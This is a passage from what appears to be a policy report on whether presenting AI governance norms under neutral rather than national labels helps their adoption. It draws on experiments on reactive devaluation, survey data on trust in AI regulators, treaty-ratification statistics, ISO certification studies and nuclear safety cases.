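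There are two possible reasons for the difference. The experiment varied who was said to support the plan but not who wrote it, so it did not test devaluation in quite the same form. Its manipulation was also weak. When respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that most Palestinians supported the plan, the average was 3.0 among those who had heard of Palestinian opposition and only 3.5 among those who had heard of Palestinian support. Yet *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* found that Israeli Jews rated an Israeli concession differently depending on whether a news report said the opponents had accepted or rejected it.

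Respondents in the 2006 experiment also preferred a plan that the two publics viewed similarly. About 55 percent would vote for the plan when the two publics leaned the same way or when respondents heard nothing about either, compared with 46 percent when the publics leaned opposite ways. The difference was only marginally significant, but respondents also thought a plan viewed similarly by both sides was more likely to be put into effect. Even when majorities on both sides opposed the plan, 52 percent would have voted for it. Someone promoting an AI norm might therefore gain more from showing that Beijing and Washington dislike it equally than from hiding who wrote it.

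### When discounting a rival's proposal makes sense

A rival drafts terms to suit itself, so its enthusiasm for a proposal is some evidence that the terms suit it. Ross, like Maoz and colleagues, accepted that people who are unsure what a proposal is worth can reasonably consider who supports it.

Suppose Arvenia, the invented country from earlier, is considering a protocol for testing AI models. A fair protocol would benefit Arvenia by 10 units, while a tilted one would harm it by 20, perhaps by making its developers disclose methods that other countries' developers can keep secret. Arvenia's officials know from experience that 60 percent of one rival's proposals are tilted, compared with 20 percent of those from an international standards body.

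Before anyone reads the text, the rival's protocol has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8, and the standards body's has one of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Officials should therefore reject the rival's protocol and accept the standards body's, even if the two texts turn out to be identical.

Now Arvenia's engineers review the text. Their review passes 95 percent of fair protocols and 20 percent of tilted ones. If the rival's protocol passes, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that it is tilted:

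(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.12 ÷ 0.50 = 24 percent

The table gives the same calculation for both sponsors, and for a second review by engineers who work independently of the first.

| Stage | Chance the rival's protocol is tilted | Its expected value | Chance the standards body's protocol is tilted | Its expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 60% | −8 | 20% | 4 |
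| After passing one review | 24% | 2.8 | 5% | 8.5 |
| After passing two reviews | 6% | 8.1 | 1% | 9.7 |

The gap between the two sponsors shrinks from 12 to less than 2, so a sponsor's name matters most to small states that cannot judge the text for themselves. Paying for such a state's engineers to review a protocol would help a sound proposal more than a neutral name would, and would also protect the state from bad proposals.

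The rival could also publish its protocol anonymously. Suppose Arvenia's officials guess that a quarter of anonymous protocols come from the rival and the rest from bodies like the standards organisation. They would put the chance of a tilt at 30 percent and the expected value at 1, and accept the protocol without a review. If they had known who wrote it, they would have put the value at −8, so the rival would gain an adopter because the neutral label hid information the officials needed.

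Officials might learn from such mistakes. If rivals removed their names so often that more than a third of anonymous protocols came from them, an unreviewed anonymous protocol would have a negative expected value, and Arvenia should reject them all, including the fair ones. Neutral presentation is therefore useful only while most of the people who use it have nothing to hide.

People seem to discount proposals more than this reasoning would justify. Maoz and colleagues found devaluation even in proposals whose terms left little room for doubt, and the Stanford students marked down a plan from their own university. But the experiments didn't measure how often participants expected the other side to deceive them, so nobody can say how much of Gorbachev's 46-point disadvantage was prejudice and how much was a fair guess about Soviet proposals. If officials discount a Chinese testing protocol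 out of prejudice, they lose nothing if it is relabeled, but if they discount it because of past experience, they need evidence about the text.

### Endorsement by allies and international bodies

A proposal can also come from a third party. In *The impact of third-party communications on the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations*, Maoz (1999) gave Israeli Jews a press report of an appeal for Israeli concessions, which came from an American source in one version and a Palestinian source in the other. People responded more favourably to the American appeal, and the size of the difference depended on whether they were hawks or doves.

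The United States was a third party in those talks, but it was also Israel's closest ally. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of attributing a proposal to an ally, and gives little evidence about attributing one to a neutral party. A Chinese AI norm that Singapore promoted to American officials would be a closer parallel than one presented by an anonymous committee. Anyone using this approach would need a sponsor whom the audience trusts and who is willing to be associated with the norm.

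The political scientist Katerina Linos tested whether foreign examples could win over voters in the United States, where politicians seldom campaign on what other countries do. In *Diffusion through Democracy* (2011), she found that Americans changed their positions on family policy substantially when they learned what the United Nations recommended or what other countries had chosen. She extended the argument to health and employment law in a 2013 book, *The Democratic Foundations of Policy Diffusion*. Linos argues that politicians have an electoral reason to copy a policy because voters are readier to support it when they know that it works abroad or has international approval.

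Linos also compared the policies of wealthy countries and found that governments disproportionately copied the countries whose news their citizens followed. Voters hear mostly about large and nearby countries. International organisations had most influence where citizens took an interest in the wider world. These results connect a laboratory effect to what governments did, although large neighbours also trade with each other and share lawyers and consultants, which could explain some of the copying. They suggest that a recognisable country of origin can help a norm by giving voters a familiar example to look at, much as the prominence hypothesis predicts.

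The most detailed evidence on the United Nations comes from Pakistan. Anjum, Chilton and Usman (2021), in *United Nations endorsement and support for human rights*, surveyed 614 students and teachers on university campuses in Islamabad between December 2014 and January 2015. They asked about four reforms that a UN report had recommended:

- a larger quota of seats for women in the national and provincial legislatures;
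- an end to pardons that perpetrators of "honour" crimes negotiate with their victims;
- a rise in the minimum age at which girls can marry, from 16 to 18;
- repeat polls in precincts where women cast less than 10 percent of the votes.

OpenGlobalRights' *Using experiments to improve women’s rights in Pakistan* describes an experiment in which half the participants, chosen at random, were told that four proposed reforms came from the United Nations. The other half heard the same proposals with no source. Of those told about the UN's role, 65 percent agreed with the proposals, compared with 48 percent of the others. Support was higher for each of the four proposals, and participants who knew of the UN's role were also more willing to say that they would take action to help bring the reforms about.

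In Islamabad, a proposal from a named international body did 17 points better than one with no name attached. A promoter who removes a national label without adding an international one may therefore miss much of the benefit. An AI protocol that a respected body adopts and publishes as its own may do better than one that circulates as "good practice".

In this setting, the UN's name neither raised nor lowered support among people who had no confidence in the organisation. But those are often the people a promoter most needs to persuade, and a host chosen for its neutrality will not persuade them unless they already accept that it is neutral. The researchers recruited on university campuses because they were worried about the survey team's safety. They think students and teachers were the people most likely to change their minds because of a UN proposal, so the average increase in support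 would probably have been smaller among the general public.

An international body's endorsement also carries more weight when it is unanimous. In two survey experiments on a national sample of Americans, support for a US military intervention was six to ten points higher when the UN Security Council endorsed it unanimously than when the Council approved it over dissent. Unanimity also made people less likely to blame their own government if the intervention ran into unexpected trouble. An AI norm that a UN body adopted over American or Chinese objections would thus carry a weaker endorsement. But drafters often secure unanimity by weakening the text, so a body's endorsement may be most persuasive when the norm is least demanding.

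Even a neutral choice of language can make a proposal less welcome. *Lingua Franca as a Hidden Barrier to Conflict Resolution* (2022) describes studies in which people thought less of a peace proposal received in a lingua franca, a common language for groups with different native languages. The common language made them feel more hatred and less sympathy towards the other side. Most AI safety documents circulate in English, which their authors may regard as a practical default. For readers in Beijing or Paris, translating a norm may increase its uptake more than removing a logo would, and it doesn't require changing the sponsor.

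### Labels on AI systems and regulators

*One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (2026), by the political scientist Edmund Cheng, reports one of the few experiments that vary only the origin of an AI system. The experiment attributed the same model, with the same performance, to participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. Participants judged the model partly by the political identity attached to it and partly by what it could do.

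The open-source label is the closest that any of these studies comes to neutral branding for AI. It resembles the unnamed analysts in the Cold War study, except that people can look up who contributes to an open-source project. Participants responded to national labels, but that does not mean they would accept the open-source one at face value. A project with mostly American contributors might keep some of its American reputation.

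Two companion studies by Cheng help explain where the reactions come from. One analysed social media discussion of a domestic hardware company under foreign sanctions, a well-known foreign AI system and a celebrated domestic one. People applied stories of national victimhood from the sanctions to the foreign AI system, and described the domestic system in terms of breakthroughs and pride. In the other, a preregistered survey experiment, messages presenting technology as a national threat made people feel less positive about the foreign AI system. A government can therefore make people less receptive to a foreign norm without mentioning it, by publicising an unrelated dispute such as export controls.

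Research on China has similar findings. *ChatGPT, A New Battlefield of Techno-Nationalism in China* (Dong, Walker and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper that Cheng co-wrote, found that people who saw ChatGPT as part of a contest between nations had emotional responses to it that went beyond what the product does. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* links Chinese users' trust in ChatGPT and its Chinese competitor DeepSeek to their national identity. In a pilot experiment with 199 Americans, foreign ownership made people less willing to encourage the use of an AI technology, while technical sophistication made almost no difference. In a second version of the analysis, the effect of foreign ownership was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant, as one might expect with such a small sample.

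These studies concern products, and people may judge rules differently. A foreign AI system might collect its users' data or favour its maker's views for as long as they use it. A protocol for testing whether a model can help make pathogens poses neither risk once engineers have copied it. This is a reason to expect a smaller penalty for foreign norms than for foreign products, except where a norm requires companies to send their results abroad.

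The best evidence on regulators is a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The table uses figures from Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*. Each median is the figure for the middle country of the 25, and the last two columns give one country's split between people with favourable and unfavourable views of the regulator.

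| Regulator | Median share who trust it | Median share who do not | Trust among those who view it favourably | Trust among those who view it unfavourably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 61% (Poland) | 17% (Poland) |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 57% (Turkey) | 12% (Turkey) |
| China | 27% | 60% | 55% (Turkey) | 21% (Turkey) |

In every country surveyed outside the United States, people who liked the United States were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In all 25 countries, people who liked China were also more likely to trust China to do so. Few respondents can have compared the three sets of rules, so many probably based their answers on their opinion of the country. A label effect would produce this pattern, but it is hard to call the relationship causal, since a good opinion of a country and trust in its regulators may be two measures of one attitude.

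In the median country, 48 percent of people distrust the United States. That is more than double the 22 percent at which dropping a sponsor's name began to help in the calculation from the Cold War figures. The real threshold is probably higher, because doubting an American regulator is a milder attitude than fearing the Soviet Union. The survey still gives promoters of American norms some reason to put another name on them, at least in most of Europe. Promoters of European norms have less reason to do so, since more people trust the EU than distrust it.

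Individual countries differ widely from the medians. At least six in ten adults in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trust the United States on AI, as do half or more in South Korea, Hungary, Indonesia and South Africa. Kenyans, Nigerians, South Africans and Indonesians are also more likely to trust China than not. Removing an American or Chinese name from a proposal might well reduce its appeal in Kenya. In Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, about a third or fewer trust even the EU.

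Labeling a proposal as Chinese would hurt its uptake most in the countries whose agreement may matter most. In Pew's survey, only 13 percent of Americans and 7 percent of Japanese adults trust China to regulate AI. Americans trust the EU to regulate AI about as much as they trust their own country, at 43 and 44 percent. Pew did not survey people in China, so the figures don't show how much people there trust the US to regulate AI.

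Trust also differs between left and right within countries. In Spain, 45 percent of people on the right trust the United States to regulate AI, against 21 percent on the left, and in Australia the figures are 53 and 15 percent. The left often trusts the EU more than the right does, as in the Netherlands, where 85 percent of the left and 61 percent of the right trust it. An American brand might therefore help a norm under a right-wing Spanish government and hurt it under a left-wing one. A neutral name would win less enthusiasm from either, but a change of government would affect the norm less.

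### From public opinion to government policy

Most participants in these studies were members of the public, but officials decide whether a state adopts an AI norm. Officials usually know who drafted a text and can ask engineers to check it, so they have less need to judge it by its label. However, they answer to ministers and voters who have not read the text. An official who privately thinks a Chinese protocol is sound may still reject it because it would be too hard to defend in parliament.

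An experiment that put matching questions to political elites and the public found that elites underestimated how much people respond to cues from international organisations. Elites who thought the public was isolationist underestimated this most. A minister might therefore reject a UN-backed AI norm because they wrongly expect voters to punish them for accepting it.

Experiments can include officials, though they rarely do. For *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, Abendroth-Dias interviewed 65 AI experts and government officials, then ran a survey experiment with 1,310 people in the EU and the United States, including policymakers and regulators. The experiment varied the risk that participants read about (disinformation, job losses or online child safety) but left out who proposed the regulation. Disinformation and child safety affected conservatives' views more than those of liberals,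 who already supported regulation more. Someone seeking broad support for a norm could therefore change the risk it emphasises as well as the name it carries.

For *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*, Hawkins, Wolferts and Nielson (2018) built a website summarising more than 400 evaluations of development policies and tested different messages to attract Peruvian officials to it. A similar study on AI could measure behaviour, which the opinion experiments do not, by sending regulators the same testing protocol under different sponsors' names and recording who opens it, asks questions about it or puts it into a draft rule.

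Approval is at best the first of the four levels of uptake. The main UN treaty on women's rights has 189 parties out of 193 UN members, yet some scholars think human rights sometimes get worse after states sign such treaties. After the Islamabad survey, Punjab, one of Pakistan's largest provinces, passed a law in 2016 to protect women from violence, and the National Assembly passed bills on rape and honour killings. Anjum and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the UN's endorsement influenced the law or the bills.

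The experiments also isolate the effect of the label, which is seldom possible in real politics. Pedestrians surveyed in the 1980s could not check whether Gorbachev had proposed the plan, but a ministry considering an AI protocol can quickly look up its drafting history, and domestic opponents have reason to publicise it. Relabelling probably has less effect on officials who already know the origin than on survey participants who know only what the researcher tells them.

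These studies used the same wording under every label, so they also cannot show whether presenting norms neutrally makes them less demanding. An experimenter could run the fair test described earlier by giving officials a strict and a soft version of an AI protocol, each under an American, a Chinese and a UN label. If officials accepted the strict version under the UN label about as readily as the soft version under the American one, promoters would have less reason to soften a norm when they change its label.

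## Statistical studies of wide adoption and weak commitments

The experiments on labels left open whether demanding norms lose adopters. Political scientists have studied this question using treaty ratification records, and management researchers have used counts of companies certified under international standards.

### Why high compliance can mean little

Downs and colleagues used the history of particular agreements to support their claim that states mostly keep treaties because the treaties require little of them.

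The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers at the existing level. Its successor, SALT II, allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Both sides could comply while roughly following their existing plans. In the Mediterranean, where ecologists had persuaded governments to set up new environmental agencies, states agreed on a clean-up plan by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution then increased.

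Deeper commitments were broken more often when nobody enforced them. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was the most ambitious arms control agreement of its time and had the most violations. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent heavier than Japan had announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about.

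Oil tanker regulation shows how enforcement can improve compliance. From 1954 to 1978 an international rule limited oil discharges at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required separate ballast tanks, which inspectors can see, and port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the required certificate. Each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect.

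Downs and colleagues chose these cases to answer scholars who thought enforcement unimportant, so the cases are not a representative sample. They accepted that some deep agreements hold without much enforcement. They also said they did not know whether states must choose between a demanding agreement and a widely joined one.

### Which treaty terms keep states away

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested this on 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They read each text and recorded whether it contained features such as numerical targets or provisions for monitoring. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the number of states that had ratified a treaty by 2006, holding the other features constant. That number ranged from 1 to 180. The regression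 also accounted for older treaties having had more time to gain ratifications.

| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance open to all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
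| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |
| A secretariat in an existing body | −16% | No |

Numerical targets reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement apparently did not. If this holds for AI, a promoter who removes the paragraph on inspections to attract signatures may give up verification without gaining any. The finding on monitoring is uncertain, because the standard errors imply that the true effect could lie anywhere between 22 percent fewer ratifications and 43 percent more. Bernauer and colleagues also couldn't rule out that most monitoring in these treaties exists only on paper, in which case states had no reason to fear it.

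Assistance had by far the largest estimated effect, but the estimate is probably too high. Negotiators are most likely to offer developing countries money when a treaty needs many of them to join, and such treaties would have attracted more members anyway. The effect was strongest among the poorest quarter of countries, which fits the simpler explanation that they joined because the treaty helped them pay for compliance. An AI agreement that paid for testing staff in Arvenia, the invented country from earlier sections, might therefore gain members while keeping its text strict.

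Treaties also attracted about 45 percent fewer ratifications when they protected something shared internationally than when they protected something domestic, such as a country's own wildlife. States can benefit from a shared good without helping to provide it. Safety from a dangerous AI model is also a shared good, which is a reason to expect an AI treaty to attract fewer ratifications, whatever it is called.

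These results do not refute Downs and colleagues, partly because the two groups measured depth differently. Bernauer and colleagues recorded what a treaty's text contains, while Downs and colleagues asked how much a treaty changes what states would otherwise have done. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer has numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement, and 164 ratifications in the data. By the first measure, it is a deep treaty that nearly every country joined. But Downs and colleagues cited research finding that countries had made most of the cuts before they ratified it, so by their measure it was fairly shallow.

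The sample also includes only treaties that negotiators finished. If a government kept a subject off the agenda, or insisted on a weaker text before it would sign, the stronger treaty does not appear in the data. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably underestimated how much specific obligations deter states.

The treaty data are of little use for studying neutral presentation because they record targets and inspectors but not who first proposed a treaty, what its drafts were called, or whether its promoters described it as technical. If a sponsor failed to win support for a strict text, then softened it and gave it a neutral name, only the final version would be in the sample. The regression would attribute all the extra ratifications to the softer terms.

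The closest test of a neutral host in the data is the comparison between types of secretariat. Treaties administered by an existing body, such as the UN Environment Programme, attracted no more ratifications than treaties without a secretariat, but treaties that sent disputes to an outside body, such as the International Court of Justice, attracted significantly more. States may care more about who judges them than about who administers the treaty, although the study was not designed to separate the two.

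### How a British standard became an international one

Voluntary management standards are a clear example of neutral best practice. An international body publishes a general description of how a well-run organisation works, and companies choose whether to follow it. The best known is ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards from the International Organization for Standardization in Geneva. Guler, Guillén and Macpherson (2002), in *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices*, traced its spread across 85 countries.

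ISO 9000 is based on BS5750, which the British Standards Institution published in 1979. British companies already held about 6,000 BS5750 certificates when auditors issued the first ISO 9000 certificates in 1987. More than a hundred countries later adopted the international version as their national quality standard, and the number of certificates grew quickly almost everywhere.

| Country | Certificates, September 1993 | Certificates, December 1998 |
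|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 28,096 | 58,963 |
| United States | 2,059 | 24,987 |
| Germany | 1,534 | 24,055 |
| Japan | 434 | 8,613 |
| China | 35 | 8,245 |
| India | 73 | 3,344 |
| World | 46,571 | 271,847 |

Britain's share of the world's certificates fell from 60 percent to 22 percent in five years, which is a strong example for promoters of neutral presentation. The new name may well have helped the standard spread, since it is hard to imagine over a hundred governments adopting a document called British Standard 5750 as their own.

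But other things changed at the same time. An international committee of experts wrote the new text, so the standard was partly renegotiated. The European Union recognised the certificates as part of building its single market, the British government promoted them abroad, and large buyers began asking suppliers for them. Guler and colleagues do not report how many firms outside Britain had adopted BS5750 under its original name, which one would need to know to isolate the effect of the new name.

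Their statistical results suggest that buyers and trade encouraged certification. They followed the number of certificates in each country from 1993 to 1998 and compared each country with itself over time, which removes fixed national differences. A 10 percent rise in a country's trade ties to places with many certificates went with about 7 percent more certificates the next year. A 10 percent rise in government spending as a share of the economy went with 4.5 percent more, and a 10 percent rise in the stock of foreign investment went with about 4 percent more. Competing in the same products as heavily certified countries had a smaller effect. Both this effect and that of government spending lost statistical significance in one check on the method.

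A country's output of technical articles on quality and production had no reliable effect. Theories of expert communities predict an effect, since local engineers who already accept a standard should speed its adoption. The comparison over time may have hidden one, because a country's stock of expertise changes little in six years. When Guler and colleagues allowed for differences between countries, technical articles did matter.

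*Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* supports the same account with data on more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. The standard spread partly up supply chains, from customers to their suppliers, so a firm that exported goods to a country could end up adopting that country's management practices. A supplier in Singapore whose multinational customer demanded a certificate had a good reason to get one even if it disliked the standard or knew it was British.

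An AI testing standard might spread in the same way if governments and large companies bought only from certified developers. Neutral presentation would then matter mainly to the buyers, who need to demand the standard from suppliers in many countries without appearing to favour any one country.

### Certificates without changed practice

Under ISO 9000, an accredited outside auditor, called a registrar, examines a company's documents and procedures, usually awards a certificate for three years, and returns for further audits. In the mid-1990s, certification cost a firm $187,000 on average. It therefore looks like verified compliance, the highest of the four levels of uptake.

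The registrar, however, verifies the company's management process, not the quality of its products. Studies of whether the standard improves products or performance have found mixed results, and Guler and colleagues limited their conclusions to the spread of certificates. Similarly, an AI developer could earn a certificate for a well-documented risk process and still release a dangerous model if the standard did not require it to act on bad results.

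Researchers have looked more closely at decoupling, the gap between formal adoption and practice, in ISO 14001, the organization's standard for environmental management. In the most direct test, Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared certified facilities that had implemented the standard to varying degrees with uncertified ones. Facilities that implemented it thoroughly had better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Ferron Vilchez (2016) reports that those that had invested little time or money in it performed no better than uncertified ones. In the sample as a whole, certified and uncertified facilities did not differ significantly.

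Other studies disagree about whether the standard works. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed Swedish manufacturers for 12 years, 66 with management systems based on ISO 14001 and 50 without, and found no significant differences between the two groups in six environmental areas. The comparison accounted for improvements that firms had made before adopting the standard. With only 116 firms, the study could have missed a modest effect. Arocena, Orcos and Zouaghi studied 583 listed companies in 46 countries between 2009 and 2018 and found that adoption reduced carbon intensity and raised profits. Listed companies face more scrutiny from investors than most firms do, which may partly explain why the two studies' results differ.

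Potoski and Prakash offer a reason why a voluntary standard could work. They compare ISO 14001 to a club whose members do the work of meeting its rules and in return share its good reputation. A standard that belongs to no country can therefore have a valuable brand. That brand also attracts companies that want the reputation without the work, and Christmann and Taylor (2006) point out in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards* that such standards are effective only if certified firms comply.

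None of these studies compared a neutral standard with the same standard under a national name, so they cannot show that neutrality causes decoupling. Companies might have treated a British or German environmental certificate just as casually.

### When breadth makes up for depth

An invented example shows how much extra adoption a weaker text needs to justify itself. Suppose that 193 countries hold equal shares of some AI risk. A strict agreement attracts 40 adopters, each of which cuts its share by half. A looser version attracts 120, each of which cuts its share by a tenth. Counting one country's whole share as one unit, the totals are:

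- strict agreement: 40 × 0.5 = 20 units
- loose agreement: 120 × 0.1 = 12 units

The two are equal when the ratio of adopters matches the ratio of cuts:

loose adopters ÷ strict adopters = strict cut ÷ loose cut

Here the strict cut is five times the loose one, so the loose agreement would need five times as many adopters to achieve the same total cut. That is 200, more than the number of countries. Alternatively, its 120 adopters could each cut a sixth instead of a tenth.

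The strict text does more good than the loose one unless it loses over 80 percent of the adopters that the loose one would attract. Bernauer and colleagues estimated that numerical targets reduce a treaty's ratifications by about 30 percent, and their standard errors allow for a loss of up to about half. With a 30 percent loss, 84 countries would join the strict agreement rather than 40, and the cut would be 42 units.

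Decoupling also changes the totals. If inspectors ensure that 90 percent of the strict agreement's cuts take place, but only half of the loose agreement's cuts do, the strict agreement's total becomes 18 and the loose agreement's becomes 6.

Suppose that three critical states, those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose, each hold 32 percent of the world's risk, and the other 190 countries share the remaining 4 percent. The table shows how much the world's total risk falls.

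| Critical states that join | Strict agreement, 40 adopters | Loose agreement, 120 adopters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| One | 16.4% | 3.5% |
| All three | 48.4% | 9.8% |

The number of adopters now hardly matters. If all three critical states reject the strict text but accept the loose one, the loose agreement does better, at 9.8 percent to 0.4 percent. But if even one critical state accepts the strict text, the strict agreement beats a loose one that all three have joined, because the break-even ratio is still five to one and now applies to critical states, of which there are only three.

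This assumes that risky work stays where it is. Developers might move from the strict country to the other two. The loose agreement would be better if more than 40 percent of the risk that the strict agreement removed reappeared elsewhere. The case for a loose agreement is therefore strongest when the critical states compete closely and none will commit without the others.

Bernauer and colleagues found similar effects when they analysed richer, poorer, larger and smaller countries separately, so powerful states do not seem especially sensitive to demanding terms. But a wealthy country is not always critical to an agreement, and the states that an AI agreement most needs may be those with the most to lose from it.

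### Whether shallow agreements deepen

The calculations above compare agreements at one moment. Defenders of starting with weak agreements reply that these bring states together, build trust and produce information, and that members can strengthen them later. The managerial school, which Downs and colleagues were answering, expects cooperation to grow this way, through consultation, technical help and openness.

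Some well-known agreements fit the pattern. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no targets for reducing harmful chemicals and offered no assistance. The Montreal Protocol and its amendments added both. World trade rules became stricter through successive rounds of negotiation over nearly fifty years.

Theory also offers some support. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models an agreement whose members cooperate only partly. Membership can start small and grow, and broad, shallow, short-lived agreements leave some countries better off and none worse off than narrow, deep, long-lived ones. Because this advantage applies to short-lived agreements, the model is a poor argument for adopting a vague text and leaving it in place for decades.

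Deeper terms seem to need stronger enforcement, not just time, which counts against the optimistic view. Downs and colleagues pointed out that under the old trade rules, members had authorised retaliation only once. When members agreed to larger concessions in the 1990s, they also made authorisation automatic unless every member objected. As European states integrated further, they gave their common court more power to punish violations.

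Deepening a treaty's commitments can also reduce participation. In the treaty data, 170 states had ratified the UN's framework convention on climate change, which imposed few obligations, and 109 had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which added numerical targets for richer countries. Kyoto had been open for about six fewer years, which explains some of the gap.

Individual success stories are weak evidence because people remember the agreements that grew and forget those that did not. An analysis of 647 environmental agreements is a fairer test. Agreements with trade provisions that restricted economic activity later gained more amendments and members. Such provisions give companies in non-member countries a reason to press their governments to join. An AI agreement could similarly let members sell advanced chips only to one another, but promoters who present a norm as neutral best practice would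 probably leave out such a clause.

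## Nuclear cases: peer review, physical protection and inspections

For decades, nuclear exporters have made trade conditional on safety and security rules. Engineers and governments have also spread nuclear practices by voluntary means, such as confidential advice between power companies and non-binding recommendations. American organisations wrote or promoted many of these rules and practices, usually through international bodies that presented them as common practice. The cases differ in how much the practice demanded, who hosted it, and whether a recent accident had frightened the people who had to adopt it.

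### Reactor peer review

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American power companies responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which experienced staff examine how other companies run their reactors. The industry had no worldwide equivalent until 1989, after a reactor had exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986.

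Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on 15 May 1989. Many of its programmes followed INPO's, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. Nearly all of the 150 authorities that ran nuclear plants in 31 countries attended the founding meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' report from the meeting, *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*. Lord Marshall, the head of Britain's state electricity generator and WANO's first chairman, told attendees he regretted that operators had seen the need for such a body only after accidents.

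The dates support him, since the American model had been available for seven years before Chernobyl. But the accident does not explain why Soviet operators accepted a system copied from the United States. WANO's structure probably helped. It has regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo and a small coordinating office in London, so a Soviet plant could join through an office in its own capital, as the Chernobyl plant did. The World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* adds that Western technical help to Eastern Bloc operators increased vastly after the accident. Because fear of another accident, the Moscow office and the technical help all came within a few years of each other, nobody can now tell which of them were necessary to persuade Soviet operators.

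WANO now has more than 125 members, which run more than 460 reactors. No AI norm has been formally adopted nearly as widely. According to WANO's *Safety is everyone's business*, the founders put aside "their competitive and regional differences".

In a WANO review, staff from several companies visit another company's plant, compare its practices with their own and advise its managers. World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* describes discretion and trust as vital to these reviews, which is why few people outside the industry have heard of WANO. An engineer may admit a weakness to a visiting colleague that he would hide from a journalist or regulator. The labour standards helpdesk in Geneva made a similar trade-off when it gave up naming companies to stay neutral.

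The drawback of confidential reviews is that outsiders cannot use them as evidence. The Tokyo Electric Power Company, whose Fukushima Daiichi plant suffered three meltdowns after a tsunami in 2011, was a WANO member. No published review shows whether visiting reviewers had noticed the plant's weak flood defences or how the company responded. Peer review lets someone other than the operator check a plant, but it provides no verification to a neighbouring country worried about fallout, because that country cannot see the results.

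WANO also copied INPO's visits but not all of the pressure behind them. The World Nuclear Association notes that INPO has tighter sanctions because it works within a single country's regulations, laws and economy. Theorization predicts this kind of loss. A different name would not have prevented it, because WANO's members answer to about thirty governments and no single regulator has authority over all of them.

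Even a technical host can become politically awkward. In July 2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Chornobyl plant moved permanently from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre (Chornobyl NPP, *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre*, 2022). Because WANO has several centres, the plant could leave the Russian one without leaving the organisation.

### Guarding nuclear material

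Physical protection means the fences, guards, locks and staff checks that stop people from stealing plutonium or highly enriched uranium, a few kilograms of which are enough for a bomb. In the early 1970s, the UN-affiliated International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) brought experts together to recommend how states should do this. Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, dates the first version to March 1972 and an expanded one to 1975. The IAEA published the expanded text under a neutral name, INFCIRC/225 (information circular 225). Revisions followed in 1977, 1989, 1993, 1999 and 2010.

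George Bunn, an American lawyer who helped negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), wrote the fullest account of how states received the experts' work on protecting nuclear material, *Raising International Standards for Protecting Nuclear Materials from Theft and Sabotage* (Bunn, 2000). He explains that the experts produced recommendations rather than a treaty. IAEA inspectors check states' accounts of their nuclear material, but the agency did not direct them to check whether the material was guarded, so they had no duty to report a missing fence.

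In 1995, after a series of smuggling cases, the IAEA began offering review missions to countries that invite them, using INFCIRC/225 as a benchmark (Stanley Center, 2019). By 2000 the agency had reviewed mostly smaller countries. Those willing to make improvements had usually received money for them from European Union members, Japan or the United States.

In 1997 the US Department of Energy adopted the goal of guarding weapons-usable material as well as it guards nuclear weapons, an idea from a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. The United States then pressed other countries to raise their standards, which led to the fourth revision of INFCIRC/225. That revision was stricter than the third but fell well short of the American goal, as Bunn's comparison shows.

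| Subject | American standard for stored weapons | INFCIRC/225, fourth revision (1999) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to plan for | An armed attack with vehicles, helped by an insider | Whatever threat each state identifies |
| Storage | A vault with one entry, two strong fences and a lit open area | An inner area within a protected area |
| Guards | Armed guards and electronic monitors, with armed backup nearby | Guards may be unarmed if an armed force can arrive in time |
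| Staff checks | A full background investigation | Each state judges trustworthiness in its own way |
| Access | Always two cleared people together | Two people only when one is a temporary worker |
| Tests | Unannounced tests by outsiders | Tests by the operator, which a government agency reviews |

The table compares two finished standards, so it does not prove that anyone diluted an American draft. Bunn also thought the United States had largely ignored its own standard. Some of the differences reflect local habits more than reluctance. Britain and Japan disliked putting armed guards at storage sites. Japanese experts saw little need for background investigations because, they argued, their society was stable and colleagues sharing one large room kept an eye on each other.

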